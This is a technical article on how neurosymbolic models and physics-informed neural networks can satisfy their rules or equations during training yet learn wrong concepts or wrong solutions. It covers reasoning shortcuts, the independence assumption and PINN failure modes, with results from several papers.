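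Denying the premise is harmful when the rule is the only source of information about the conclusion. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested this by removing the label from every six in MNIST and supplying the rule that an image is a six if it looks like a nine when turned upside down. A good network would classify most upside-down sixes as nines and conclude that the originals are sixes.

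| Method | Overall accuracy | Upside-down sixes not called nines | Sixes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| NeurASP | 87.6% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

With the semantic loss, the network always predicted that the premise was false and never recognised a six. Its overall accuracy also fell, perhaps because a network that doesn't classify upside-down sixes as nines will also miss real nines.

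Takemura and Inoue suggest that the semantic loss lets a network spread its probability over other digits without settling on one. A simpler explanation is that the gradient pushes p down much harder than it pushes m up. The labels cover only the other nine digits, so training on them teaches the network never to answer "six", and m starts close to zero. The network produces a probability by squashing an unrestricted number into the range from 0 to 1, and the squashing function is nearly flat at both ends, so a value of m near zero is slow to change. With this effect included, the push to lower p is (1 − p)/m times as strong as the push to raise m, which is 30 times as strong if p = 0.7 and m = 0.01.

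Their method links each network output to one logical statement, which they say forces the network to commit to an answer. They acknowledge that this can't be the whole explanation, because NeurASP has a similar link and recognised no sixes, while DeepStochLog succeeded with a different approach. Their method also did much worse on USPS, a set of digits from American mail, where it recognised 42.4% of the sixes. A network can also avoid denial and still learn the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that correctly stops for pedestrians and red lights while confusing the two.

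### The independence assumption

The semantic loss multiplies p by 1 − m, which is correct only if the two predictions are independent given the image. This means that, for a given image, information about whether Peach is there would not change the network's estimate for Mario. Most systems assume this because the network then needs only n outputs for n statements, instead of a probability for each of the 2ⁿ combinations.

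Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that treating predictions as independent distorts what a network can learn. They prove that independent predictions reach zero loss only if some of them are completely certain and those alone guarantee the rule. For "P implies M", either p must be 0 or m must be 1. If a blurred image is equally likely to show both characters or neither, the right predictions are p = m = 0.5, and the rule is certain to hold. But the semantic loss is still 0.288, and training pushes the network towards a certainty that the image doesn't justify.

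For some rules, the solutions with zero loss are also disconnected from one another. In MNIST addition, a common benchmark, the network is given images of two digits and learns only from their sum. If the sum is 5, the pair might be 2 and 3 or 1 and 4, and a network that predicts each digit independently can't move gradually from one answer to the other without the loss rising. A network that starts towards the wrong pair may therefore get stuck there.

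A network that predicts a probability for every combination avoids both problems in theory. Van Krieken and colleagues tried this on a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on. A network that predicted each lamp independently always ended up predicting with certainty that one particular lamp was off. The network that predicted combinations could express any mixture of the allowed ones, but its predictions still tended towards near-certainty. They found that adding a term that rewarded uncertainty counteracted this.

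*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes the criticism, attributing the 2024 conclusions to a non-standard semantic loss that leaves out negative examples. It also reports experiments in which independence helped by preventing a winner-take-all effect, where one of several acceptable answers takes all the probability. The fuller model's drift towards certainty in the traffic-light test looks like the same effect. But Xu and colleagues' definition of semantic loss has no term for negative examples either. The objection therefore limits the criticism to networks that learn from the rule without such examples, but does not refute it for those networks.

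How much the independence assumption matters also depends on the input. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) points out that if an image determines every answer, the correct predictions are all certain, and independent outputs can express them. If something blocks part of a self-driving car's view, independent outputs may not be able to express the correct predictions. Even when they can, training may not find those predictions.

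Designers can also keep the network's outputs independent and let the rules create the dependence, as *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes of a system called DeepProbLog. For example, a network could predict whether Peach is present and, separately, whether Mario would be present without her. The program then counts Mario as present if either answer is yes, so no output can break the rule that Mario is present whenever Peach is. If the two predicted probabilities are 0.5 and 0, there is a 50% chance that both characters are present and a 50% chance that neither is.

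### The cost of an exact answer

Computing the semantic loss means adding up the probabilities of all the allowed combinations of outputs, a task known as weighted model counting. This is trivial with two outputs, but a 4 × 4 grid has 24 edges, which give about 16.8 million possible combinations. No known method is fast for every rule, even when the predictions are independent.

Xu and colleagues reduce the work by rewriting the rule. "P implies M" is equivalent to "not P, or M", but adding the probabilities of those two alternatives gives 1 − p + m, which counts the case of Mario alone twice and can exceed 1. (Capping it at 1 gives the Łukasiewicz formula.) The alternatives in the equivalent rule "not P, or both P and M" never overlap, so adding their probabilities gives the correct answer, (1 − p) + pm. A computer can rewrite larger rules in this form once, before training, and reuse the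 result at every step. Each step then takes time proportional to the length of the rewritten rule, which is still enormous for some rules.

Adding up a separate loss for each rule takes less computation, but it changes the objective. If a designer accidentally lists "P implies M" twice, the exact loss at p = m = 0.5 is still 0.288, while the sum is 0.575. Rules that partly overlap also get extra weight.

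Relaxing the independence assumption also has drawbacks. One method that van Krieken and colleagues discuss lets each output depend on earlier ones, but replaces the exact probability of the rule with an approximation. Another averages several independent models. They proved that two models are enough to connect all the zero-loss solutions, but the number needed to express every kind of uncertainty can grow exponentially with the number of statements.

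### Which translation to use

Takemura and Inoue also compared fuzzy operators on MNIST addition. Multiplying truth values to represent "and" gave 91.7% accuracy on individual digits, compared with 87.5% for the Łukasiewicz version and 82.9% for Gödel logic, which takes the minimum. Computing the same product through logarithms gave 90.5%. The two calculations are mathematically identical, so differences of about a point probably mean little, but the other gaps are larger. In the 2020 experiments, multiplication also did best among sets of operators taken from a single fuzzy logic, with 96.5%, compared with 95.3% for Gödel and 94.9% for Łukasiewicz.

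These results favour multiplication, as does the fact that it often gives the same probability as the semantic loss. Yet the semantic loss failed completely on the unlabelled sixes. In MNIST addition, every training example comes with a sum that the network's digits must match, so the network can't satisfy the rule by predicting that a premise is false. With an implication whose conclusion has no labels, the network can satisfy the rule on every image by always predicting that the premise is false. A designer who trains on such a rule should therefore measure how often the network predicts the premise to be true when it is.

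## Why can a model obey every rule and still learn the wrong concepts?

A label for the final answer stops a network from satisfying a rule by predicting that its premise is false, but it doesn't ensure that the network gives the rule's terms their intended meaning. Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network reports whether each appears in the camera image, and a program applies the rule to the two reports. If the network reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian, the car still stops exactly when it should, because the rule treats the two alike. Like the reversed rule for Peach and Mario, this is a *reasoning shortcut*, a solution that satisfies the rules and predicts the right final answers while its intermediate concepts mean something unintended.

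Training examples in this setting usually have labels for the final answer (here, whether to stop) but not for the concepts, because marking every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of images is expensive. The model is meant to learn the concepts from the rules instead.

The shortcut does no harm as long as the car only has to decide when to stop. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues stress that a model with a shortcut can be as accurate as a correct one and follow the rules just as well. Problems arise when someone uses the concepts for anything else. The car stops for a pedestrian but gives a red light as the reason. If the same network is used in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. An engineer may prove that the car always stops when the network reports a pedestrian, but the network reports a pedestrian when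 there is a red light, so the proof doesn't show that the car stops for pedestrians.

### Counting the shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a shortcut as a way of predicting concepts that reaches the best possible value of the training objective but doesn't match the true concepts. Training for longer or with a better algorithm can't remove shortcuts, because the correct solution scores no higher.

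To count them, Marconato and colleagues assume that each image determines its true concepts and that the concepts determine the final answer. Let g be the true concepts in an image, let β(g) be the answer that the rules derive from them, and let α(g) be the concepts that the network reports. The mapping α is optimal if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

The number of optimal mappings is the number of functions α that pass this test. One of them is correct and the rest are shortcuts. (If there are at least two, a model may also be able to mix them in any proportion.)

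In the driving example there are four kinds of scene. The table shows the correct reports and two shortcuts.

| True scene | Correct | Swapped | Everything is a red light | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | neither | go |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Both | both | both | red light | stop |

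The network has to report a scene with neither as "neither", since only that report lets the car go. It can report each of the other three scenes in any of the three ways that make the car stop. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 optimal mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. More generally, n combinations of concepts that lead to the same answer contribute a factor of nⁿ, provided that all of them occur in training and the network can learn any mapping.

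Marconato and colleagues derive four conditions from this count. The rules matter because they fix β. The training data matters because α has to pass the test only for combinations that occur in it. The training objective matters because extra terms can impose further tests. The network's design matters because it determines which functions α the network can learn.

A network's design can greatly change how many mappings are optimal. In MNIST addition, a network that takes in both digit images together has about 5 × 10⁷⁸ optimal mappings, including one that swaps the left and right digits. If the same network processes each image separately, only the correct mapping remains. It must then give both images in a pair of sevens the same value, and since they add up to 14, that value must be 7. The same argument works for every digit.

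In an experiment on this task, Marconato and colleagues trained networks with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks until they were nearly optimal, then checked their concepts. Between 83% and 100% of the networks that took in both images at once had learned a shortcut, even though the training data contained every pair of digits. None of the networks that read one image at a time had. On another task, where the label is 1 if an odd number of three bits are 1, the networks always learned a shortcut unless the design treated every bit in the same way. Giving each bit its own network would not rule out shortcuts, since inverting any two of the three bits leaves the label unchanged.

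Choosing another way to turn the rules into a loss doesn't help either. The translations agree when every concept has a probability of 0 or 1, so a confident shortcut that is optimal for one of these three systems is optimal for the others too.

### A digit-addition case in full

A small training set shows where shortcuts come from when each image is read separately. Marconato and colleagues used images of the digits 0 to 3 in three combinations: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The network may report any digit from 0 to 9, and it has to satisfy

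α(0) + α(1) = 1, α(0) + α(2) = 2 and α(1) + α(3) = 4.

By the first equation, α(0) is either 0 or 1, and each choice determines the rest. These are the only two mappings that fit.

| Image shows | Intended mapping | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |

The shortcut reads 0 and 3 as one too high and 1 and 2 as one too low. Every training pair has one digit from each group, so the errors cancel. A new pair of 0 and 3 would give 5 instead of 3. Adding either the pair 0 and 0 or the pair 1 and 2 to the training data would exclude the shortcut, because two errors in the same direction can't cancel.

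Adding a second task can also exclude the unintended mapping. Suppose its labels are products instead of sums: 0 × 1 = 0, 0 × 2 = 0 and 1 × 3 = 3. On their own, the products allow 20 mappings, more than the sums do, because 1 and 3 can be swapped and 2 can be read as any digit. But the products require α(0) = 0, and combined with the sums this leaves only the intended mapping.

The trained networks behaved much as the equations predict. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a network's detections of a concept that are correct with the share of true instances it detects. A perfect score is 100%.

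| Labels used in training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Products | 37.6% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Both | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.3% |

The networks trained on sums got every digit wrong, as the shortcut does. With products, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks never recognised the digit 2, the only digit that the products leave undetermined. All three systems predicted the products almost perfectly, so comparing their predictions with the labels did not reveal the problem.

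### Symmetries in the rules

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding values for a set of unknowns without breaking any rule. Here the unknowns are the concepts that the network assigns to each kind of image. The task has no shortcuts if the problem has exactly one solution. They mostly consider one-to-one solutions, in which every concept is used exactly once.

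They trace shortcuts to symmetries, which are ways of exchanging concepts that leave all the rules satisfied. In one of their examples, four kinds of image A, B, C and D stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rules are

A + D = 3 and B + C = 3.

No rule connects the pair A and D with the pair B and C. The digits within each pair can swap, and so can the pairs themselves. Written in the order ABCD, the one-to-one solutions are 0123, 0213, 1032, 1302, 2031, 2301, 3120 and 3210. Only 0123 is intended, so the other seven are shortcuts. Adding the constraint B = 1 forces C to be 2 and leaves 0123 and 3120. Adding A = 0 as well leaves only 0123.

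It might seem that the problem is the missing connection, but adding the rule A + B = 1 connects all four images and still leaves 0123 and 1032. Modular arithmetic gives another connected case. Suppose three kinds of image X, Y and Z stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules are

Y = X + 1 and Z = Y + 1,

where counting wraps round from 2 to 0. The solutions are 012, 120 and 201. Each is a rotation of the others, and the single constraint X = 0 removes both shortcuts. In ordinary arithmetic, without the wrap, the same two rules would allow only 012.

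Rules can allow shortcuts even if swapping any two concepts would break a rule. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task with no shortcuts must pass this swap test, but the modular rules pass it too, because exchanging only two of the three values always breaks a rule. Some disconnected rules are safe if the network must read different digits differently. In a task called MNIST-Half, the sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two determine 0 and 1. If the network may report only the digits 0 to 4, it can read the images of 2, 3 and 4 as 2, 3, 4 or as 3, 2, 3 or as 4, 1, 2. Only the first, correct reading gives all five digits different labels, because the second uses 3 twice and the third reuses 1.

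No known simple condition guarantees a single solution, so Takemura and colleagues use a program to search for alternatives, called shortcuts. They prove that deciding whether any exist is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast for every set of rules. On the tasks they tried, though, the search took about half a second or less. When it finds a shortcut, a repair procedure picks an image that the shortcut misreads, adds the image's correct concept as a constraint, and searches again.

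They applied this to eight tasks from rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024 for studying shortcuts. The search stopped after 10,000 solutions. The last column shows how many concepts the repair procedure had to fix when solutions did not need to be one-to-one.

| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Concepts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
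| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

In the arithmetic tasks, one or two facts are enough to determine which concept each output stands for. In BDD-OIA and Kandinsky, the procedure had to supply the concept for every output because the rules didn't determine any of them. This probably makes the rules look weaker than they are, because Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up examples for the last four tasks, and a full training set could exclude many more solutions.

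The two failures are odd because each round of the published procedure fixes an output that was still free, so it should finish after at most 8 rounds for CLE4EVR and 21 for SDD-OIA. The paper reports no success within 100 rounds and attributes this to weak constraints and the difficulty of minimal repair, but neither would stop the procedure from fixing every output. The code may differ from the published procedure.

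### When two labels should be enough

MNIST-EvenOdd is a useful test because its shortcuts are easy to list. The training data contain 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Both digits in a pair are even or both are odd. In either order, the sums are

- 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8
- 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9.

The even sums still hold if the network adds a whole number from 0 to 5 when it reads 0, 2 or 4 and subtracts the same number when it reads 6 or 8. The odd sums still hold if it adds a number in the same range to 1 and 3 and subtracts it from 5, 7 and 9. The two numbers can be chosen independently, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 mappings, which matches the 35 shortcuts in the table plus the correct mapping. Marconato and colleagues give 49 mappings, apparently because of a counting mistake. The only one-to-one shortcut uses 5 for both numbers. It reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9,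 1 and 3, and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4.

Concept labels for one even and one odd digit should be enough to identify all the digits, since each label fixes the shift for its group. Marconato and colleagues labelled the 4s and 9s, and also tried two additions that need no concept labels. The first, *reconstruction*, trains another network to redraw the image from the reported concepts and some information about handwriting style, which should be difficult if different digits have the same name. The second, an entropy term, rewards the network for using all ten digits equally often. Every network read one image at a time. The table gives F1 scores for the digits.

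| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Entropy term | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Entropy term and labels | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

With nothing added, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks scored 99.3% and 98.1% on the sums while getting almost every digit wrong. The best DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks models used only three different digits. Two of the 36 mappings use only three digits, one with 2, 4 and 6 and the other with 3, 5 and 7. The second mapping, for example, turns 4 + 8 into 7 + 5, which also equals 12.

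In theory, the labels for 4 and 9 leave only the correct mapping, but on their own they weren't enough for training to find it. DeepProbLog didn't learn to recognise even the labelled 4s and 9s. With Logic Tensor Networks, concept labels interfered with the rest of the training, so their term had a weight of only 0.01. With the semantic loss, the network recognised the labelled digits but still misread others. That system uses a separate neural layer to predict the sum, and Marconato and colleagues suspect that this extra flexibility makes the concepts harder to correct.

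The entropy term seems to have helped by moving the networks away from solutions that use only a few digits, so that two labels could then rule out the one-to-one shortcut. The term couldn't have been enough alone, because that shortcut also uses every digit. Reconstruction has the same limitation, since an image of 0 that is always called 5 is as easy to redraw as one that is always called 0.

### Shortcuts on real roads

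BDD-OIA consists of frames from real driving videos, with about 16,000 for training and 4,500 for testing. The labels mark which of four actions are possible: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The rules connect these actions to 21 concepts, such as a green light, a clear road or an obstacle in the left lane. Marconato and colleagues calculate that there would be more than 10⁹⁰⁰ optimal mappings if every permitted combination of concepts occurred in training.

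They trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, using image features from an existing object detector. The dataset includes concept labels, so they could score the learned concepts against these labels and also train on them. The scores are the average F1 over the actions and the average F1 over the concepts.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Action labels and entropy term | 72.1% | 48.1% |
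| Action and concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| Action and concept labels, entropy term | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Concept labels only | 64.8% | 60.3% |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by 3, so a designer who looked only at the actions would choose a network with worse concepts. The last row suggests that about 60% is close to the most this network can achieve, even when it learns the concepts directly. The gap between 39% and 60% is therefore a better estimate of the harm from shortcuts than the gap between 39% and 100%.

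Some of the remaining error comes from the concept labels. In many frames where a left turn was possible, the annotators had marked as absent the concepts that would justify it. All versions of the model learned to do the same, so for left turns the labels didn't prevent the concepts from collapsing into one another.

### What each remedy costs and what it leaves

We can compare remedies on the four-scene driving example by counting how many of the 27 mappings each one leaves. The counts for reconstruction and concept labels follow from formulas by Marconato and colleagues. In the second task, the ambulance must stop in an emergency only if there is a pedestrian.

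| Remedy | Cost | Mappings left | A shortcut that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 27 | Everything is a red light |
| Reconstruction | a second network | 6 | Pedestrians and red lights swapped |
| Second task | labelled examples of another task | 4 | A red light reported with every pedestrian |
| Concept labels, one kind of stopping scene | labels for both concepts | 9 | Red lights reported as pedestrians |
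| Concept labels, two kinds | labels for both concepts | 3 | Scenes with both reported as a red light |
| Concept labels, all three kinds | labels for both concepts | 1 | none |
| Uncertainty estimates | several trained models | 27 | all, but some become visible |

Concept labels are the only remedy here that removes every shortcut by itself, but the rules were supposed to make them unnecessary. Choosing the labels carefully reduces how many are needed. Takemura and colleagues suggest listing the valid mappings, asking for the label on which the mappings disagree most, discarding those that the answer contradicts, and repeating. For the images A, B, C and D, this takes two labels. If there are M valid mappings and r concepts, no strategy can guarantee finding the correct mapping with fewer than log M / log r labels. But the experiment with 4s and 9s shows that a set of labels that is sufficient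 in theory may be too small to steer training.

Training on several tasks at once worked very well on digits, and it doesn't require anyone to label concepts. But the designer has to find a second task that uses the same concepts and distinguishes the ones the first task lets the model confuse. The ambulance's task separates pedestrians from red lights because, in an emergency, an ambulance must stop for pedestrians but not for red lights. A second task whose rule also joined the two with "or" would not separate them.

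Reconstruction needs no labels, but it can remove only shortcuts that merge different concepts, and redrawing complicated images is hard. Marconato and colleagues didn't include it in their driving experiment. The easiest remedy, processing each object separately with one shared network, works for digits because they come as separate images. A street scene isn't divided this way, and separating out the pedestrians and traffic lights would mean already solving most of the task the model is supposed to learn.

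Uncertainty estimates are meant to show which concepts the rules leave open, not to correct them. In the three-sum case, a model that gave equal weight to both valid mappings would give an image of 0 equal probabilities of being 0 or 1, so the designer could see that a label for this image would be useful. A single network with independent outputs can't represent this mixture without also giving some probability to classifying the pair 0 and 1 as two 0s or two 1s, which have the wrong sum. Averaging several separately trained models avoids this problem but requires more training. It also works only if the models learn different mappings, because models that all learn the same shortcut make the same predictions.

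Prototypes are representative examples with which a network compares each new image. Andolfi and Giunchiglia proposed a prototype-based method in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), which Takemura and colleagues describe as encouraging models to rely on correct internal evidence. If a person picks the examples and names what they show, each prototype is in effect a concept label that can influence how the network labels every image resembling it. A few pictures of pedestrians could then be enough to keep the network from swapping pedestrians and red lights. How many images a prototype influences depends on how the network measures similarity. A pedestrian at night may look more like other night scenes than like a pedestrian in daylight, and for such images either name would again satisfy the rule.

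## Why can a network satisfy a physical equation in training and still be wrong?

Reasoning shortcuts arise when the rules allow more than one solution, whereas a differential equation with suitable initial and boundary conditions often has exactly one. In that case, a network that satisfied the equation and these conditions everywhere would be right. But training measures violations at only finitely many points, and it can stop before reaching the solution. Either way, the loss may look low while the network's answer is almost entirely wrong.

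### How a PINN solves an equation

*Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017; journal version 2019) introduced physics-informed neural networks (PINNs). A PINN takes a place x and a time t and returns a number u(x, t), such as the temperature at that place and time. The network is itself the candidate solution, so training it means solving the equation for one starting condition. A new starting condition normally requires new training.

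The usual example of failure is the convection equation,

uₜ + βuₓ = 0,

where uₜ is the rate at which u changes over time at a fixed place and uₓ is its slope in space. It describes something that a steady current carries along at speed β without changing its shape, such as a patch of warm water in a stream. In the standard test, x runs from 0 to 2π and t from 0 to 1. The initial condition is u(x, 0) = sin x. The boundary condition is u(0, t) = u(2π, t), so whatever leaves at the right edge re-enters at the left. Only one function meets all these requirements: sin(x − βt), which is the starting wave shifted to the right by βt.

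Computing the residual requires the derivatives of the network's output with respect to x and t. A network is a long chain of simple operations with known derivatives, which software can combine using the chain rule. This technique, called automatic differentiation, gives derivatives of the network itself at any point, without a grid of neighbouring values. During training, it also computes how the loss changes with each weight.

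The loss is the sum of three averages:

L = mean of (u(xᵢ, 0) − sin xᵢ)² over points at time zero
 + mean of (uₜ + βuₓ)² over the collocation points
 + mean of (u(0, tₖ) − u(2π, tₖ))² over points on the boundary.

The first term uses correct values of u, but only at time zero, where they are given as part of the problem. The loss contains no correct values of u for any later time.

Raissi and colleagues tried the method on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow whose solution develops a nearly vertical front. With 3,021 weights, 100 initial and boundary points and 10,000 collocation points, training took about a minute on one graphics card and gave a relative error of 0.067%. (Relative error is the typical size of the error divided by the typical size of the true solution, so outputting zero everywhere gives an error of 100%.) They had no proof that training would find the solution.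 They said it needed enough collocation points, but their results didn't make clear how many were enough. With the same 100 initial and boundary points, the error was 6.6% for 2,000 collocation points, 27% for 4,000, 0.07% for 7,000 and 0.22% for 8,000.

### Two ways to lose a wave

In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) trained PINNs on the convection equation with increasing values of β. The networks did well when β was small. When β exceeded 10, the relative error, averaged over at least ten runs, rose to almost 100%, even though the solution is a single moving sine wave. The networks matched the wave only for a short time.

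One reason is that the zero function satisfies the convection equation and the boundary condition, and violates only the initial condition. A network can therefore fit the sine at time zero, drop to zero soon afterwards, and violate the equation only during the drop. Multiplying the true solution, sin(x − βt), by a time-varying amplitude a(t) gives a residual of a′(t) sin(x − βt), which is zero whenever the amplitude is constant. If the amplitude falls from 1 to 0 between two rows of collocation points, the training loss is zero.

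The network can also let the wave fade while satisfying the equation everywhere. Every smooth function of x − βt satisfies uₜ + βuₓ = 0. When β = 50, the wave crosses the interval about eight times by t = 1, and the boundary condition requires it to re-enter at full strength each time. A wave that re-enters slightly weaker after each crossing violates only the boundary condition, and always by a small amount.

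The following table compares these functions for β = 50, with collocation points in rows 0.05 apart in time and all three loss terms weighted equally.

| Function | Training loss | Loss over the whole domain | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true solution | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Zero everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Sine at t = 0, zero from t = 0.05 | 0 | more than 10 | 98% |
| Wave that re-enters weaker each time, and not at all after t = 0.55 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 76% |

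More training can't correct the sudden drop, because its training loss is already zero, but more collocation points would expose the error. Adding points doesn't change the loss of the fading wave, but the true solution has a lower loss, so further training could still reach it. The three main explanations researchers have offered for PINN failures differ over which of these situations the networks are in.

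### A hard loss landscape

Krishnapriyan and colleagues blamed the loss landscape, the surface formed by plotting the loss against the network's weights. They varied the weights of trained networks in two directions and plotted the loss. The surface was smooth at β = 1 but became complex and lopsided at larger values. They concluded that the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, had got stuck in a local minimum with a high loss. Giving the equation term less weight in the loss made the surface simpler but left the error high.

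They also showed that the network could represent the solution. In their first remedy, *curriculum* training, they train the network with a small β, then use its weights as the starting point for a slightly larger β. Their second remedy divides time into short segments. The network learns the solution up to t = 0.1, for example, and its prediction at that time becomes the initial condition for the next segment.

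| Problem | Remedy | Error with ordinary training | Error with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 20 | Curriculum | 75% | 1.0% |
| Convection, β = 30 | Curriculum | 90% | 2.0% |
| Convection, β = 40 | Curriculum | 96% | 5.3% |
| Convection, β = 30 | Segments of 0.1 | 74% | 10.5% |
| Convection, β = 40 | Segments of 0.1 | 83% | 24.1% |
| Reaction–diffusion | Segments of 0.1 | 94% | 2.4% |

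(In the last row, a substance both spreads and multiplies, and its diffusion and reaction coefficients are both 5.)

The curriculum networks had the same design as the ones that failed, so a lack of capacity can't explain the failure. But the remedies don't show what the cause was. A network that starts from a good solution for β = 29 already represents a moving wave, which would help whether the problem were a local minimum, a sudden drop between collocation points, or an optimiser that stops too soon.

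A related explanation is that the equation term in the loss can outweigh the boundary term. Basir and Senocak (2022), in *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, studied equations whose residual contains second derivatives. One of their test solutions was sin(15πx), whose second derivative is about 2,200 times as large as the function itself. The loss squares these values, so the equation term can be millions of times larger than the boundary term. Basir and Senocak found that adjusting the weight of the boundary term by hand could improve the predictions.

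### Training that stops too soon

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, argued that no barrier separates the failed networks from the true solution. Computers usually train neural networks in single precision, which uses 32 bits per number and holds about seven significant digits. Double precision uses 64 bits and holds about sixteen. Xu and colleagues took a network that had failed on the convection equation in single precision and continued training it from the same weights in double precision. The loss fell slightly further and the error fell steeply. If the network had been stuck in a separate local minimum, the loss would have had to rise before it could fall.

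They traced the early stop to L-BFGS, the optimiser that most PINN researchers use. It stops when its latest steps change very little, and the usual software sets the threshold at 10⁻⁷. In single precision, the gap between 1 and the next larger number is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so rounding can erase a small but useful change, and the optimiser then stops as if it had finished. The problem worsens during training because the weights grow, which makes the rounding coarser, and the gradients shrink.

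Xu and colleagues compared the two precisions on four standard problems. They used a 101 × 101 grid of collocation points (10,201 in total) and set β = 50 for the convection problem.

| Problem | Training loss, single precision | Error, single precision | Error, double precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 0.013 | 76% | 0.7% |
| Reaction | 0.199 | 98% | 5.0% |
| Wave | 0.017 | 28% | 0.8% |
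| Allen–Cahn | 0.470 | 97% | 5.5% |

Only two of the four failures in single precision combine a low loss with a wrong answer. In the other two, the loss is high. On the reaction problem, the trained networks reached a loss of 0.199, only slightly below the loss of about 0.22 that outputting zero everywhere would give. Comparing the two would have shown that training had achieved very little. The loss on the Allen–Cahn problem is even higher.

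The convection result is close to the fading wave in the earlier table. A fade that ends at t = 0.55 gives the same loss and error as these networks. This doesn't prove that they learned a fading wave, but it shows that a network can have a loss of 0.013 and an error of 76% even if it does no better at the collocation points than between them. It also fits the claim that there is no barrier, because making the wave fade more slowly lowers the loss at every step, all the way to the true solution. The reductions become tiny near the solution, where halving the error removes three quarters of a loss that is already very small.

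Double precision is therefore a convincing remedy on a dense grid. Xu and colleagues said that it eliminates the failures altogether, but they didn't vary the number of collocation points, so their results can't show whether it also works on a sparse grid.

### Overfitting to the collocation points

Leiteritz and Pflüger (2021), in *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, had already seen networks fail when collocation points were scarce. They trained a PINN to predict the motion of a weight on a spring, starting at rest from position −2. With 68 randomly placed points, the network reproduced the oscillation. With 32, its prediction followed the oscillation up to a large gap between two points, then dropped to zero and stayed there. Zero also satisfies the equation, because it describes a weight at rest in the middle position. The residual peaked sharply where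 the drop began.

They tried two repairs. First, they penalised the steepest change in the residual, which restored the oscillation with the same number of points. Second, they spaced the points evenly to avoid large gaps. Nearly all of their 30 training runs succeeded with about 20 evenly spaced points, whereas most failed with 20 random points. Using both repairs, they got a good result from 12 points.

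Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, extended this explanation to the standard failures. For a PINN, overfitting means making the residual small at the collocation points and leaving it large elsewhere. They checked for this by computing the loss on 10,000 random points not used in training. In failed runs on the convection and wave equations, the training loss fell while the loss on the new points stayed high. Their plots of the residual over time for the wave equation show dips exactly at the collocation points.

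Their remedy resembles that of Leiteritz and Pflüger. If r is the residual, they add

(λ/2) × (rₓ² + rₜ²)

at each collocation point, and similar terms for the initial and boundary conditions. The true solution has a residual of zero everywhere, so the slopes rₓ and rₜ are zero too, and the penalty doesn't count against it. A wrong function now has to make the residual both small and flat at every point. It could still hide a drop between two rows, but the drop would need sharper bends.

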